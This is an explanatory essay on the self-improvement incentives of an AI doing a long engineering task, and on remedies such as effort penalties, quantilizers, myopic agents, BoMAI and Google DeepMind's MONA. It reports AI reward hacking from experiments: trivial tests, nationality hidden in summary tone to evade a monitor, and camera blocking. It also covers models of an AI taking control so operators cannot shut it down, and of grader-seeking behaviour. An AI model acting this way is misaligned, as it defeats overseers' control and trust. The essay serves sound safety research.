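Bostrom's paperclip maker kept testing because testing carried no penalty, so a reader of *A Little Puzzle about Termination* suggested penalising the use of resources. Suppose the finished AI has a 1 per cent doubt about its design, each check halves the doubt, and each check carries a penalty of 0.0001 on a scale where a good file is worth 1. The first check removes 0.005 of doubt, fifty times the penalty. The sixth removes about 0.00016, which is still more than the penalty. The seventh would remove only about 0.00008, so the AI stops after six checks, with a doubt of roughly one in 6,400.

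The penalty doesn't have to be exactly right. If each check carried a penalty of only a trillionth, the AI would stop after 33 checks. However, this assumes that each check removes half of the remaining doubt. If checks became less effective, a very small penalty could allow a great many of them. A very large penalty could leave the AI with no reason to start. For example, if each day of work carried a penalty of 0.001, the total penalty for a design that took 1,000 days would equal the design's value.

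A penalty on effort discourages self-improvement less than it discourages checking, because improvement can save effort. Suppose the AI has no deadline and doesn't care when it finishes, but each day of work carries a penalty of 0.0001. If it starts the design right away, the total penalty is 0.1. If it first spends 100 days doubling its speed, it works for 600 days in total and the penalty is 0.06. The penalty therefore gives an AI that was indifferent to speed a reason to improve itself, and the decision again depends on the break-even test. The faster AI would also do a seventh check that it would otherwise skip, since the penalty for each check would be halved.

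The kind of improvement the AI has reason to pursue depends on what its builders penalize. If they penalize the number of days the task takes, renting twice as many computers is a good way to reduce the penalty. If they penalize computation, extra computers don't help, because the same calculations still have to happen. The AI can then reduce the penalty only by finding more efficient methods, including better algorithms for itself. A penalty on computation therefore discourages the AI from acquiring hardware but can still give it a reason to improve its own algorithms, which is the kind of self-improvement people worry about most.

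Delegation is another problem. Yudkowsky writes in *Mild optimization* that even a sufficiently intelligent human who wanted to avoid unreasonable effort would eventually get lazy and build an AGI to do the work. A penalty on effort has to count the work of any such helper, or building one will seem to take less effort than doing the task directly.

### Choosing at random from ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent she called a quantilizer, which is less likely to look for extreme plans. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes how it works. The builders begin with a collection of ordinary actions, weighted, for instance, by how likely a person would be to take each one. The agent ranks these actions by expected utility and then picks at random from the best part of the ranking. A 0.1-quantilizer, for example,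 picks from the top 10 per cent.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives a formal definition. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the original collection, and let q be the fraction the agent picks from. A q-quantilizer chooses a with probability at most

D(a) / q.

At q = 1, the agent imitates the collection, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions in it. If actions can do some harm that the builders forgot to mention, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the expected harm of picking from the whole collection, which is ten times as high for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times as high for a 0.01-quantilizer. Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee if all we know about the hidden harm is that ordinary behaviour keeps it low on average.

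The same limit applies to self-improvement. Suppose the actions are whole plans for designing the pollutant cutter, of the sort chemists might write, and one in 10,000 has the AI redesign its own algorithms. A 0.1-quantilizer would choose such a plan at most one time in 1,000. Perhaps a third of the plans include writing a better simulator, and the quantilizer could easily choose one of those. Quantilizing therefore still allows the familiar, shallow kinds of self-improvement but makes the strange ones unlikely. This also answers Armstrong, because although turning into a maximiser may be a good way to satisfice, it is not a good way to quantilize if hardly any ordinary plan involves it.

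The guarantee is weakest when the task is hard. Suppose only one ordinary plan in a million would produce a working device. A 0.1-quantilizer would succeed at most once in 100,000 attempts. For an even chance of success, the laboratory would have to set q at no more than about two in a million, and the formula would then put no limit on plans that were originally as common as one in 10,000. Every plan in the tiny top group could involve the AI redesigning itself. A laboratory asks for a science AI because ordinary plans are not good enough, so hard tasks are likely to be the usual case.

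Long projects are also a problem, because an AI that picks from the top tenth of its options at each of ten successive stages can make a sequence of actions up to ten billion times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour. To avoid this, the AI would have to choose one complete plan at the start, which is difficult in research, where the next step often depends on the last result. Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

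Carey tested quantilizers on three simple computer tasks, each with a score that didn't quite capture what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, an AI trained only to maximize its score trapped the ball between two bumpers and let it bounce there indefinitely. By the designer's real standard, the quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three tasks. But a quantilizer clearly beat an AI that imitated the human players in only one task, which involved a hopping robot. In the other two, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator. None of these agents could improve itself, so the experiments mainly help us judge whether quantilizers are useful enough for anyone to want one.

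It is also unclear how to build a quantilizer for a task like the pollutant cutter. A researcher answering readers of the research organisation Forethought's newsletter called training one an open problem, and LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the idea more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. *Explained simply quantilizers* suggests generating N plans and using the best one, which is simpler and works almost as well. Any given plan is then at most N times as likely to be used as it would be if only one plan were generated. This is easy with a good source of ordinary plans, but a very hard task requires an enormous N.

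### Parts that never finish

All three repairs concern the goal of the AI as a whole. Yudkowsky warns that an AI with a finishable goal may still contain a part whose goal has no end, such as a subprocess that tries to improve memory efficiency as far as possible. In the pollutant-cutting AI, such a part might be the one that predicts how the device folds, if the builders set it to minimize its prediction error. It could always reduce the error a little more, so it could benefit from more data, more computers and further training long after the file was good enough.

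Such a part is not necessarily dangerous. If it only adjusts some numbers when the main program runs it, it will stop when the main program stops. The risk comes from parts that can make their own plans or influence what the main program does next. Programmers can easily create a part with an endless goal by accident. At many points in a program, code that takes the highest-ranked solution is as simple to write as code that takes a good one, and programmers write it without thinking about the difference.

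The laboratory would therefore have to find a stopping rule for the AI as a whole and for every part that could act on such a goal. Those parts would include any tools the AI writes for itself during the project, which the laboratory can't inspect before the work begins.

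## What a short time horizon removes

A stopping rule defines when an AI's file is good enough. Another approach is to shorten the AI's horizon, the stretch of future time whose results count in its choices. An improvement that takes 100 days is useful only to an agent that cares about what happens after day 100. If the AI designing the pollutant cutter cared only about today, it would have no reason to make that improvement, however hard the design was.

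Writers on AI safety call such an agent myopic. But they use "myopia" for at least four different things, and some of these discourage self-improvement much less than others.

### Four kinds of myopia

An agent can have a low discount factor, the number between 0 and 1 that a reward's value is multiplied by for each step into the future. With a daily factor of 0.9, a reward tomorrow is worth 90 per cent of the same reward today, and a reward in 30 days is worth about 4 per cent. More distant rewards are worth less, but they keep some value unless the factor is 0.

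An agent can also have a hard cut-off, where it cares about every reward until the end of the current episode (one self-contained stretch of work) and about nothing afterwards.

*Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies risks from AI, considers another kind of myopic agent, one that wants only the rewards that follow from its current action. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of an episode, so every action in the episode gets the same score. In that case, the agent behaves exactly like one that cares about the whole episode. Its horizon is shorter only if its actions get separate scores, for example from a supervisor who rates each one before seeing its later effects.

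Finally, people call an AI myopic because its builders trained it on short-term rewards, which describes its training rather than its goals. In *Open Problems with Myopia*, Xu and Hubinger distinguish myopic training from myopic cognition and warn that the first might not produce the second. Suppose a laboratory trains its AI on chemistry problems that take one day each. The AI might learn to care about the day's score, or about solving chemistry problems however long they take. Both versions would do equally well in training, because no problem lasted long enough for a 100-day improvement to help. A commenter on the post argues that rewarding myopic behaviour is therefore unlikely to be enough, at least until we understand training much better.

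### Impatience on the 1,000-day task

The earlier example, in which the AI can spend 100 days doubling its speed before it starts a 1,000-day design, shows what a low discount factor does. Suppose, as part of the same invented illustration, that the laboratory gives the AI one point for each unit of progress, where a unit is one day's work at the original speed. Let g be the daily discount factor. If the AI starts the design now, its points are worth

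1 + g + g² + … + g^999 = (1 − g^1000) / (1 − g).

If it improves itself first, it earns nothing for 100 days and then two points a day for 500 days, which is worth

2g^100 (1 − g^500) / (1 − g).

Because 1 − g^1000 equals (1 − g^500)(1 + g^500), improving first is better when

2g^100 > 1 + g^500.

This is true when g is above about 0.9935 and below 1. At 0.9935, a reward about 106 days away is worth half as much as an immediate one. A more impatient AI would rather start on the chemistry. An AI with no impatience (g = 1) would be indifferent, since it gets 1,000 points either way.

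Suppose the laboratory gives the AI a single point when it delivers the finished file. Starting now is worth g^1000 and improving first is worth g^600. Improving first is worth more for every discount factor g between 0 and 1, because it brings the reward forward by 400 days.

| Daily discount factor | Points for progress: start now | Points for progress: improve first | Point on completion: start now | Point on completion: improve first |
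|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 73 | 0.00004 | 0.002 |
| 0.995 | 199 | 223 | 0.007 | 0.05 |
| 0.999 | 632 | 712 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

At a discount factor of 0.99, an AI that earns points for progress should start the design at once, but for an AI that earns its point on completion, improving itself first is about 56 times as good. Impatience alone therefore does not remove the incentive to self-improve. When the reward comes at the end, an impatient AI has a reason to finish sooner, and self-improvement lets it do so. Most engineering projects reward only completion by default, since a half-finished pollutant cutter is useless. For impatience to discourage self-improvement, the laboratory would have to reward progress along the way, which requires being able to recognise it.

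A very impatient AI might not do the project at all. At a discount factor of 0.99, a file that arrives on day 600 is worth only about 0.0024 points today. The penalty of 0.0001 for each day of work, from the earlier discussion of effort, would add up to about 0.01 even after discounting, so the AI would do better to do nothing.

Suppose instead that the AI counts all points equally until a hard cut-off and ignores everything afterwards. If it gets points for progress and the cut-off is at 150 days, it earns 150 points by starting now and 100 by improving first. With a cut-off at 400 days, it earns 400 by starting now and 600 by improving first. The two plans earn the same if the cut-off is at 200 days. If it is at 100 days or less, this improvement is useless to the AI, but one that took only an hour could still be worth making.

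### When patience makes an AI confront its operators

The same kind of calculation applies to a more dramatic investment, in which an AI takes control away from its operators so that they can't switch it off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, modelled an AI that earns a reward r at every step for as long as it runs. At each step, the operators shut it down with probability p. The AI can take over at a one-off cost C. Saklakov assumes that the takeover always succeeds and that the AI earns no reward during the step in which it happens. Cooperating is then worth

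r / (1 − g(1 − p)),

and taking over immediately is worth

−C + gr / (1 − g).

If taking over requires giving up no reward (C = 0), it is better only when the discount factor is above (1 − √p) / (1 − p). With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, this threshold is about 0.91. A higher C raises the threshold. With the same chance of shutdown, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would give up as much as about 49 steps' worth of reward to take over.

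In the case without a cost, the threshold exists only because the AI loses one step of reward while it takes over. Without that loss, taking over would be worth r / (1 − g), and at every discount factor above 0 this is more than cooperating is worth. So impatience protects the operators only if the AI has to give something up first to take over, just as it discourages self-improvement only if the improvement delays some reward.

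A discount factor low enough to prevent slow investments may still allow quick ones. If the steps in Saklakov's model are days, an AI with a discount factor of 0.95 would take over, because a takeover takes one day. The same AI would not spend 100 days doubling its speed if it got points for daily progress.

Saklakov's AI can also earn rewards forever, so a shutdown would always deprive it of future rewards. The AI designing the pollutant cutter would have much less to lose from a shutdown, and nothing once it had delivered the file. In the model, the chance of shutdown is fixed and a takeover always succeeds. These are simplifications too, since real operators would react to what the AI did and a takeover could fail.

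### An agent in a sealed room

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent called BoMAI, short for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI is a reinforcement learner, so it learns which actions bring it the most reward. It is designed to maximize the reward in its current episode and give no weight to any reward after that.

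BoMAI's computer is in a sealed room with a human operator. BoMAI prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for the remaining steps. The episode also has a time limit.

Suppose BoMAI has to design the pollutant cutter. It might persuade the operator to rent a warehouse full of computers for it, or to build a more capable AI. But the operator has to leave the room to do either, and by then BoMAI has received all its reward for that episode. Changing the outside world therefore brings it no extra reward. Cohen and colleagues present this as an exception to the instrumental convergence thesis.

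However, BoMAI also has to *believe* that outside events can't affect its reward. It starts without knowing how the world works, so it considers a huge number of world-models, programs that predict its observations and rewards, and plans with the most probable one. A model could fit everything BoMAI has seen and still treat the reward as whatever number is stored in the computer's memory. If BoMAI planned with that model, it might try to trick the operator into starting something outside that would later change the number.

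To avoid this, the design penalizes models for the memory they use during an episode. Keeping track of the outside world as well as the room should take more memory, so the penalty favours models in which the outside world stands still until the episode is over.

Cohen and colleagues prove two main results about what happens in the long run, after enough episodes:

- BoMAI earns at least as much reward as a human mentor, who chooses its actions in some of the episodes so that it can learn. It needs the mentor less and less often.
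- If the memory penalty is severe enough, BoMAI will very probably reach a point after which it always plans with models in which it can't affect an episode's reward through the outside world.

The proofs assume that the true world-model and the mentor's way of acting are among the possibilities BoMAI considers. The safety result also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer, and that any sufficiently accurate model of the wrong kind uses more memory than the true one. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) offers some preliminary evidence for the assumption about memory. Among programs that had done well on a public set of simple control tasks, those for larger environments tended to need larger neural networks. This is weak support, since a pendulum and a two-legged walker are much simpler than a room and the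 world around it.

In *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Cohen awarded prizes to readers for their objections. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for pointing out that a short program containing simulated aliens might predict BoMAI's observations accurately. Such a program would be a strange model for BoMAI to plan with, and it is hard to say what rewards it would predict.

Nobody could run BoMAI in practice, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternative worlds. Cohen and colleagues call it "wildly intractable" and hope that someone will eventually add its safety features to a practical system. They have only informal arguments about how it would behave in its early episodes, before the long-run results apply.

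### Better thinking inside the episode

The sealed room removes the agent's reason to get help from outside, but the agent may still have reason to improve its own thinking during an episode. Cohen and colleagues claim only that any power BoMAI seeks would be limited to the box.

Like the agent in Benson-Tilsen and Soares's theorems, BoMAI always finds the best plan according to its world-model, so it can't benefit from better thinking, but a practical version could. Suppose an episode lasts eight hours and the AI can spend the first hour writing a simulator that doubles its speed. It would then do 14 hours' work in the remaining seven, compared with eight hours' work without the simulator. The cut-off removes the reason to make an improvement only if the improvement can't save more time than it takes to make before the episode ends. For an AI that can edit its own software, the improvements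 still worth making might include changes to its algorithms.

BoMAI's only actions are the messages it prints, so it has no direct way to edit its own program. This restriction comes from how its builders set up the computer, not from myopia. A laboratory that let a similar agent write and run code would have to make sure the code couldn't change the agent.

BoMAI becomes more capable from one episode to the next, but it doesn't choose to. Its algorithm updates its beliefs automatically and calls in the mentor when it expects to learn a lot. An agent that cared only about the current episode would have no reason to sacrifice reward for later learning, so Cohen and colleagues, who were planning beyond a single episode, had to write a separate rule for that.

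Designing the pollutant cutter in a single episode would also require the operator to stay in the room for up to 1,000 days. The laboratory would therefore want to split the project into shorter episodes, but it is not obvious that a short-sighted agent can do long projects that way. BoMAI would also be trying to convince the operator that the design works, which is easier than designing a device that works.

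### Three problems with a button

Even a truly myopic agent may act as if it cares about the future. Xu and Hubinger illustrate this with a button that gives an agent 1 point in the current episode but takes away 10 points in the next. A myopic agent should press it, since refraining means giving up reward now for more reward later, as an AI does when it stops working on a device so that it can make itself faster.

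One problem is that agents in different episodes may cooperate. Suppose each agent knows that the agents before and after it think as it does. If it presses the button, the previous agent probably pressed it too, so it gains 1 point from its own press and loses 10 from the previous one, for a total of −9. If it refrains, the previous agent probably refrained as well, and it gets 0. Refraining therefore looks 9 points better, even to an agent that cares only about its own episode. A series of one-day agents designing the pollutant cutter could reason similarly. Each would get more done today if yesterday's agent had spent an hour improving the simulator, so each might spend an hour improving it for tomorrow's agent.

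The agent also may not know which step it is in. Suppose the button still gives 1 point now, but takes 10 points from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that thinks there is more than a 10 per cent chance that it is already past step 1,000 won't press it, because the expected loss is more than the 1 point it would gain. Similarly, an AI that doesn't know how far along the project is might favour a general policy of early self-improvement, because it might already be in the later days that benefit from it.

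In both problems, the agent treats its choice as evidence about what other agents do, or as a policy that covers every step it might be in. An agent that considered only the future effects of its own action would ignore the agreement with its predecessors and press the button. Xu and Hubinger therefore suggest a "dumb decision theory", under which the agent would refuse to cooperate with copies of itself and would never doubt which step it was in.

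The agent must also never change itself into a different kind of agent, or create one. This requirement bears directly on self-improvement, and it is hard to meet. Causal decision theory, a standard theory that judges actions by their effects, meets most of the other requirements. But an agent that follows it would do worse in many situations than agents that follow other theories, so it would have a reason to rewrite itself. Armstrong found the same weakness in satisficers.

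Myopia doesn't determine what an agent wants. An agent with the short-term goal "do not press the button" would refrain without caring about the future. Similarly, an AI that wanted only to be as capable as possible by this evening would be very short-sighted, but it would still work on itself all day. Xu and Hubinger think training is unlikely to produce the most contrived goals of this kind. Even so, a builder who knows only that an agent is myopic can't conclude that it has no reason to improve itself.

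### Rewards from far away

These arguments matter more if real systems come to care about their rewards, and some evidence suggests that they do. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the system grading its work preferred one coding style, while the company's leadership preferred the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The difference in how the copies then wrote code showed whose preference the model followed. In a training run of OpenAI's o3 model, before any safety training, later versions followed the grader's preference more often.

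The experiment did not measure how far ahead the model looked. A follow-up by the same team, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, suggests that current models probably seek the grader's approval for its own sake rather than as a means to a long-term goal. But it adds that the results fit either explanation, and it lists distinguishing between them as an open problem.

An AI that wants reward for its current episode may also have a longer horizon than its builders expect. Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, so one episode can include many separate conversations. If the laboratory gives one reward for the whole pollutant-cutter project, the episode lasts as long as the project. The AI then has as much reason to improve itself as any other agent rewarded on completion.

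The reward for an episode could also arrive long after the episode ends. Redwood Research raises the speculative possibility that an AI would expect some future AI to take power and reward it for having helped. This would matter to an AI that wants reward for what it does now but doesn't mind when the reward comes. BoMAI's design avoids the problem, at least if the agent's world-model is right, because the operator has given all the rewards before the door opens. An ordinary laboratory keeps records of what its AI did, and someone could use them to reward the AI years later. For AIs that monitor other AIs, Redwood Research suggests not keeping such records, though it is unclear how such an AI would respond to other ways of rewarding it later.

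A short horizon can remove the reason for self-improvement that comes from a long task, but an outsider could supply a new reason by offering a reward within that horizon. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* warns that fitness-seeking AIs are often easy to satisfy and might respond to incentives from people or AIs outside the project.

A short horizon may not last. Redwood Research expects that if an AI has mostly short-term goals and a few long-term ones, the long-term goals are somewhat likely to win out as it reflects on what it wants. A long-term goal gives the AI a reason to preserve that goal, whereas a goal about the current reward gives it little reason to do so. The laboratory's AI might therefore be myopic at the start of a long project but not by the end.

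## Whether a short-sighted agent can do long engineering work

If the laboratory kept its AI short-sighted for the whole project, the AI might be unable to do the job. An enzyme that cuts up a pollutant has to fold correctly, survive in river water and keep working for weeks, and its designer has to plan for all of this in advance.

In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Evan Hubinger (evhub on LessWrong) claimed that a short-sighted agent can do such work. His plan starts with a class of myopic agents that could do everything we want from a powerful AI without having a reason to deceive us. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that finding such agents was the hard part, and compared the rest of the plan to deciding what to do after belling the cat. He asked how a myopic system would design a nanosystem. Hubinger accepted that as the test, and it is nearly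 the same job as the pollutant cutter.

### Where the foresight comes from

The case against Hubinger has three steps:

1. A useful nanosystem has effects that its designer chose in advance, and those effects unfold over hours and days.
2. Whatever produced the design must have reasoned about those effects.
3. An AI that reasons this way will also find the usual instrumental strategies, such as deceiving its operators or acquiring more computers.

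Yudkowsky thought the work the whole system does is what matters, not whether it is myopic on the inside. Transistors don't contain models of the future, but a machine made of them can still plan ahead. A commenter called TekhneMakre read this as a kind of conservation law, under which a plan can't have well-chosen distant effects unless something reasoned about them. Yudkowsky endorsed that reading.

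The third step comes mainly from another commenter, dxu, who was trying to reconstruct Yudkowsky's view and didn't necessarily share it. In this reconstruction, deception and the other instrumental strategies come from the same reasoning that makes an AI good at getting results, so nobody can cleanly remove the strategies and keep the ability. Self-improvement is one of those strategies. If dxu's reconstruction is right, an AI that can design the pollutant cutter will also see what it could do with better algorithms.

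Hubinger agreed that the AI must be able to reason about the distant future to produce the design, but denied that it must therefore have goals about that future. Its goal could concern only the action it outputs. Similarly, a ghostwriter for a chess columnist might think ten moves ahead to work out which move the columnist would recommend, without caring who wins the game.

### Imitating a tree of people

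Hubinger's main example was an AI that imitates HCH ("humans consulting HCH"), an imaginary arrangement in which a person answers a question with the help of assistants. Each assistant can pass smaller questions to their own assistants, and so on. If each person had ten assistants, a tree with six levels below the top would contain more than a million people. Nobody could run it, but an AI could try to work out what it would answer.

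If the laboratory asked for a pollutant cutter, the people in the tree would divide up the chemistry and eventually produce a file. The AI's goal would be to output something as close as possible to that file. It would have to think about river water because the people in the tree would. But once it had produced the output, nothing that happened in the river could change how well it had met its goal.

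Hubinger suspected that HCH isn't capable enough for a pivotal act, and he used it mainly to explain what he meant by myopia. For harder problems, he suggested that the AI output whichever hypothesis best combines HCH's judgement of what is plausible with the evidence. He thought this would still be safe if the AI was myopic, but not otherwise.

One worry is that an AI would try to get more computers so that it could imitate HCH more accurately. Hubinger's answer relied on a Cartesian boundary, a fixed line between the agent and the world, with actions going out and observations coming in. He called the boundary robust if the agent keeps the same idea of what its actions are, whatever else it learns. Yudkowsky asked why this would stop an agent from seeking computing power. Hubinger conceded that the boundary alone would not, but said that defining the agent's goal in terms of actions instead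 of states of the world removes the incentive. He cited a proof by the AI safety researcher Alex Turner that instrumental convergence disappears when goals concern an agent's history of actions and observations.

The pollutant cutter example shows how this is supposed to work. Suppose the AI outputs the file one page at a time, and its goal at each moment is to match the page HCH would write. If it uses its first output to rent a thousand computers, it fails to match page one. The computers might improve page two, but page two isn't part of the AI's goal when it chooses page one, so it has no reason to rent them.

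However, this depends on the goal covering only one action. An AI that wanted the whole file to match might accept one terrible page to get two hundred better ones. Turner's result doesn't rule this out, because it concerns such goals in general.

Like BoMAI's sealed room, the boundary leaves the AI free to improve its thinking before it acts, and Hubinger expected the imitator to manage its own cognitive resources well. If the people in the tree would answer, "First write a better folding simulator," a good imitator would too. So Hubinger's design removes the reason to acquire hardware from outside but leaves some reasons for self-improvement.

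### Objections to the imitator

John Wentworth, another commenter, expected Yudkowsky to say that Hubinger had only moved the foresight into HCH, which would then be the dangerous part of the scheme or, more realistically, the part that wasn't capable enough. dxu argued that a rough copy of HCH would probably lose the ability that made HCH useful, while an accurate copy would include any tendency to deceive. Hubinger replied that we should simply choose something to imitate that wouldn't deceive us. He thought HCH met that condition, and he proposed imitating it because running it directly was infeasible. dxu doubted that anything was both that safe and that powerful.

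Edouard Harris tried to restate the disagreement using the example of a trustworthy, clever man called Bob. If we could copy Bob's brain into a computer and run it a million times faster, he could spend a million years on our problem in one year of ours. We can't do that, so we train a model to behave like Bob. Yudkowsky answered that the imitation Bobs would be imperfect and would kill us if scaled up to do vast amounts of work. He said accurate copies would arrive only many years after the world had otherwise ended. Hubinger agreed that it would be unsafe to scale up a model that merely behaved like Bob, but he was proposing a model that was really trying to imitate the right thing.

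That leaves the problem of getting such a model. Richard Ngo asked why an AI that had learned to imitate HCH wouldn't simply acquire HCH's long-term goals, since it would have to do HCH's long-term planning anyway. Hubinger accepted that ordinary training on imitation would probably produce the wrong goal, and his plan includes other steps to prevent this. He thought the hardest step was finding a way to check whether a model belongs to the safe class. TekhneMakre objected that the class itself was unnatural, because an AI that imitates a person well has to organise its thinking strategically and reason about distant effects, which already makes it very close to an AI that pursues distant effects of its own. Hubinger replied that this might happen by default but didn't have to.

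One commenter questioned whether the AI needed the foresight at all. With unlimited computing power, engineers could have a program try every arrangement of 100 atoms in a tiny box and report which one transmits torque best. They could find a small logic gate in the same way, then copy an existing microprocessor design using the new gates. The engineers would do all the long-term planning. This is a fair challenge to the claim that an AI must plan far ahead to help with nanotechnology, but it assumes unlimited computing power and engineers who already know which parts they need. The laboratory wants a science AI because its chemists don't know this.

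Neither side proved its main premise. The case against Hubinger depends on useful foresight being very hard to separate from unwanted strategies. The ghostwriter example shows that they can be separated in principle, but doing so in a trained AI may still be hard. Hubinger's case depends on finding something safe and capable enough for an AI to imitate, and a way to train an AI whose only goal is to imitate it. He also said that non-deception was the only sense of myopia that mattered to him. An AI could improve itself openly, so showing that Hubinger is right would not settle whether a myopic engineer would do so.

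### An agent that thinks it can't influence anyone

Hubinger did offer one worked-out example of a suitable agent. It follows LCDT, a variant of causal decision theory in which an agent assumes that its actions can't influence any other agent. Such an agent has no reason to deceive its operators or build a helper, because it assumes that nothing it does will change what the operators or the helper decide. If its later self counts as another agent, it also has no reason to make that later self faster. Hubinger presented LCDT as a proof of concept that an optimiser could "just imitate HCH" without having a reason to turn into something else.

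HCH is made of agents, and a critic pointed out that an AI simulating it would probably need parts that count as agents too. The AI would then assume that its adjustments to the rest of the simulation couldn't affect those parts, and it would reason very badly about them. The critic accepted that LCDT removes the incentives Hubinger wanted to remove, but expected it to be too broken to do anything useful. Hubinger didn't expect the final solution to look much like LCDT either, partly because LCDT requires a precise definition of "agent", which is complicated to specify.

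### Approval instead of foresight

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a more practical training method, which keeps the AI short-sighted and gets the foresight from an overseer. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an AI earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. It targets hacks that take several steps, where an early step is useful only because of what it makes possible later.

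An ordinary reinforcement learner in situation s learns to choose the action a that maximizes

r(s, a) + the expected rewards from all later steps.

Under MONA, the agent instead learns to maximize

r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a),

where r_I is the immediate reward for the action and r_A is the overseer's approval. To decide on r_A, the overseer judges how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The agent takes a step, the overseer rates it, and training adjusts the agent using only that step's score. Rewards from later steps never count in favour of an earlier one. The overseer also has to judge the action by how good the plan seems, without waiting to see how it turns out.

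Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its present situation, its immediate reward and the overseer's approval, but not any later situation or reward. It may still have a reason to fool the overseer about the current step, but training gives it no reason to set up a reward hack for next week, even if it knows how.

This arrangement satisfies TekhneMakre's conservation law because the overseer reasons about the distant effects of the design. The AI only has to produce steps that the overseer rates highly.

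### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, and gave both methods the same rewards at each step.

In one setting, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model graded the tests for correctness, and the code earned more reward the more tests it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary learner was writing the same trivial test ten times. For a sorting problem, for example, it tested only an already sorted list, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less reward in training, but its code did better on a separate set of high-quality tests. Both results held across ten training runs for each method.

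Another setting used invented loan applications. The model had to summarise each application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it based only on the summary. The data were deliberately biased so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an honest agent could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary learner beat this by hiding the nationality in the tone of its summaries, even though a monitor was checking for it. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality on an application didn't affect its results.

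The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, so an agent can earn a second reward by blocking the camera first. Agents that planned further ahead were more likely to learn this trick, while a fully myopic agent with good approval did not. MONA could also retrain an agent that already blocked the camera every time. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from DeepMind's published data. The ordinary learner hacked its reward 91.5 per cent of the time and did the intended task 7.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0 and 99.9 per cent for MONA.

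Like self-improvement, the reward hack in all three settings is an investment. Writing an easy test or blocking a camera brings little reward itself but makes later rewards easier to get. MONA discourages the agent from making such an investment unless the overseer sees its value. The experiments are therefore relevant to the pollutant cutter, though none of these agents could change its own program, and two of the three tasks lasted only two steps.

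The programming result also depends on what the grader rewarded. Daniel Filan, who interviewed MONA's co-author David Lindner for the podcast AXRP, pointed out that a trivial test can be correct. If the grader had rewarded only correctness, MONA would not have particularly discouraged trivial tests. Lindner answered that the grader probably also favored thorough tests to some degree, as a human would, but the team hadn't tried one that rewarded only correctness. MONA may therefore work as long as unwanted investments look a little odd to the overseer, but it wouldn't help with one that looked as good as honest work.

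### How approval can fail

Approval stops protecting the overseer if it depends on actual results. Farquhar and colleagues showed this in the loan setting by basing approval on the decision a separate, unchanging copy of the model made from each summary. The agent learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of the summary, and the hacking came back. In the extreme case, an overseer who lets the whole project run and then rewards each step according to the outcome has recreated ordinary reinforcement learning.

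The published Camera Dropbox results also relied on near-perfect approval, which the researchers calculated from an agent that already behaved as intended. Heath replaced this with approval from simple learned models, which estimated how likely each action was to be part of intended behaviour or a hack. The best of these runs showed no reward hacking, but the agent did the intended task only 11.9 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that fails this often has few opportunities to hack. The pilot was also small, mostly with one run per configuration, and Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments. Longer training might produce either a competent agent or a new reward hack.

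Even with good approval, MONA doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step reward hacking. Farquhar and colleagues state that it removes only the incentive. A step that looks good now may happen to set up a hack later, or the AI may have acquired bad goals elsewhere in training. Shortening the horizon can also have unpredictable effects. The paper includes a decision problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead gains 91 points, while one that looks two steps ahead loses 91.

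### The price of an overseer who has to understand

An agent trained with MONA should usually earn less reward than one trained the ordinary way, because it won't learn brilliant strategies that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA would have found Move 37, which DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move baffled experts at first but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because people can still mostly detect and fix those systems' reward hacks.

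Filan was less sure about the example. Lee and the commentators took Move 37 seriously once they saw it, so a panel of strong players might have approved of it. He suggested training a Go program on a good amateur's approval to see how far it could surpass the amateur. Lindner liked the idea, and said that in his own work he could recognise a great research proposal he would never have thought of. This has some mathematical support, because a perfectly trained MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if approval accurately reflects how well that expert would do from each position. How much better it would do at molecular engineering is unknown.

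For the pollutant cutter, the laboratory's chemists would have to see why each step was promising, even if they couldn't have thought of the step themselves. If the design is too strange for them to see this, the AI either won't find it or will need an overseer with more foresight. Farquhar and colleagues discuss letting the overseer consult a prediction market or a research team. A more capable AI could also advise the overseer, but that AI would be doing the far-sighted reasoning that worried Yudkowsky.

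### When the overseer approves of self-improvement

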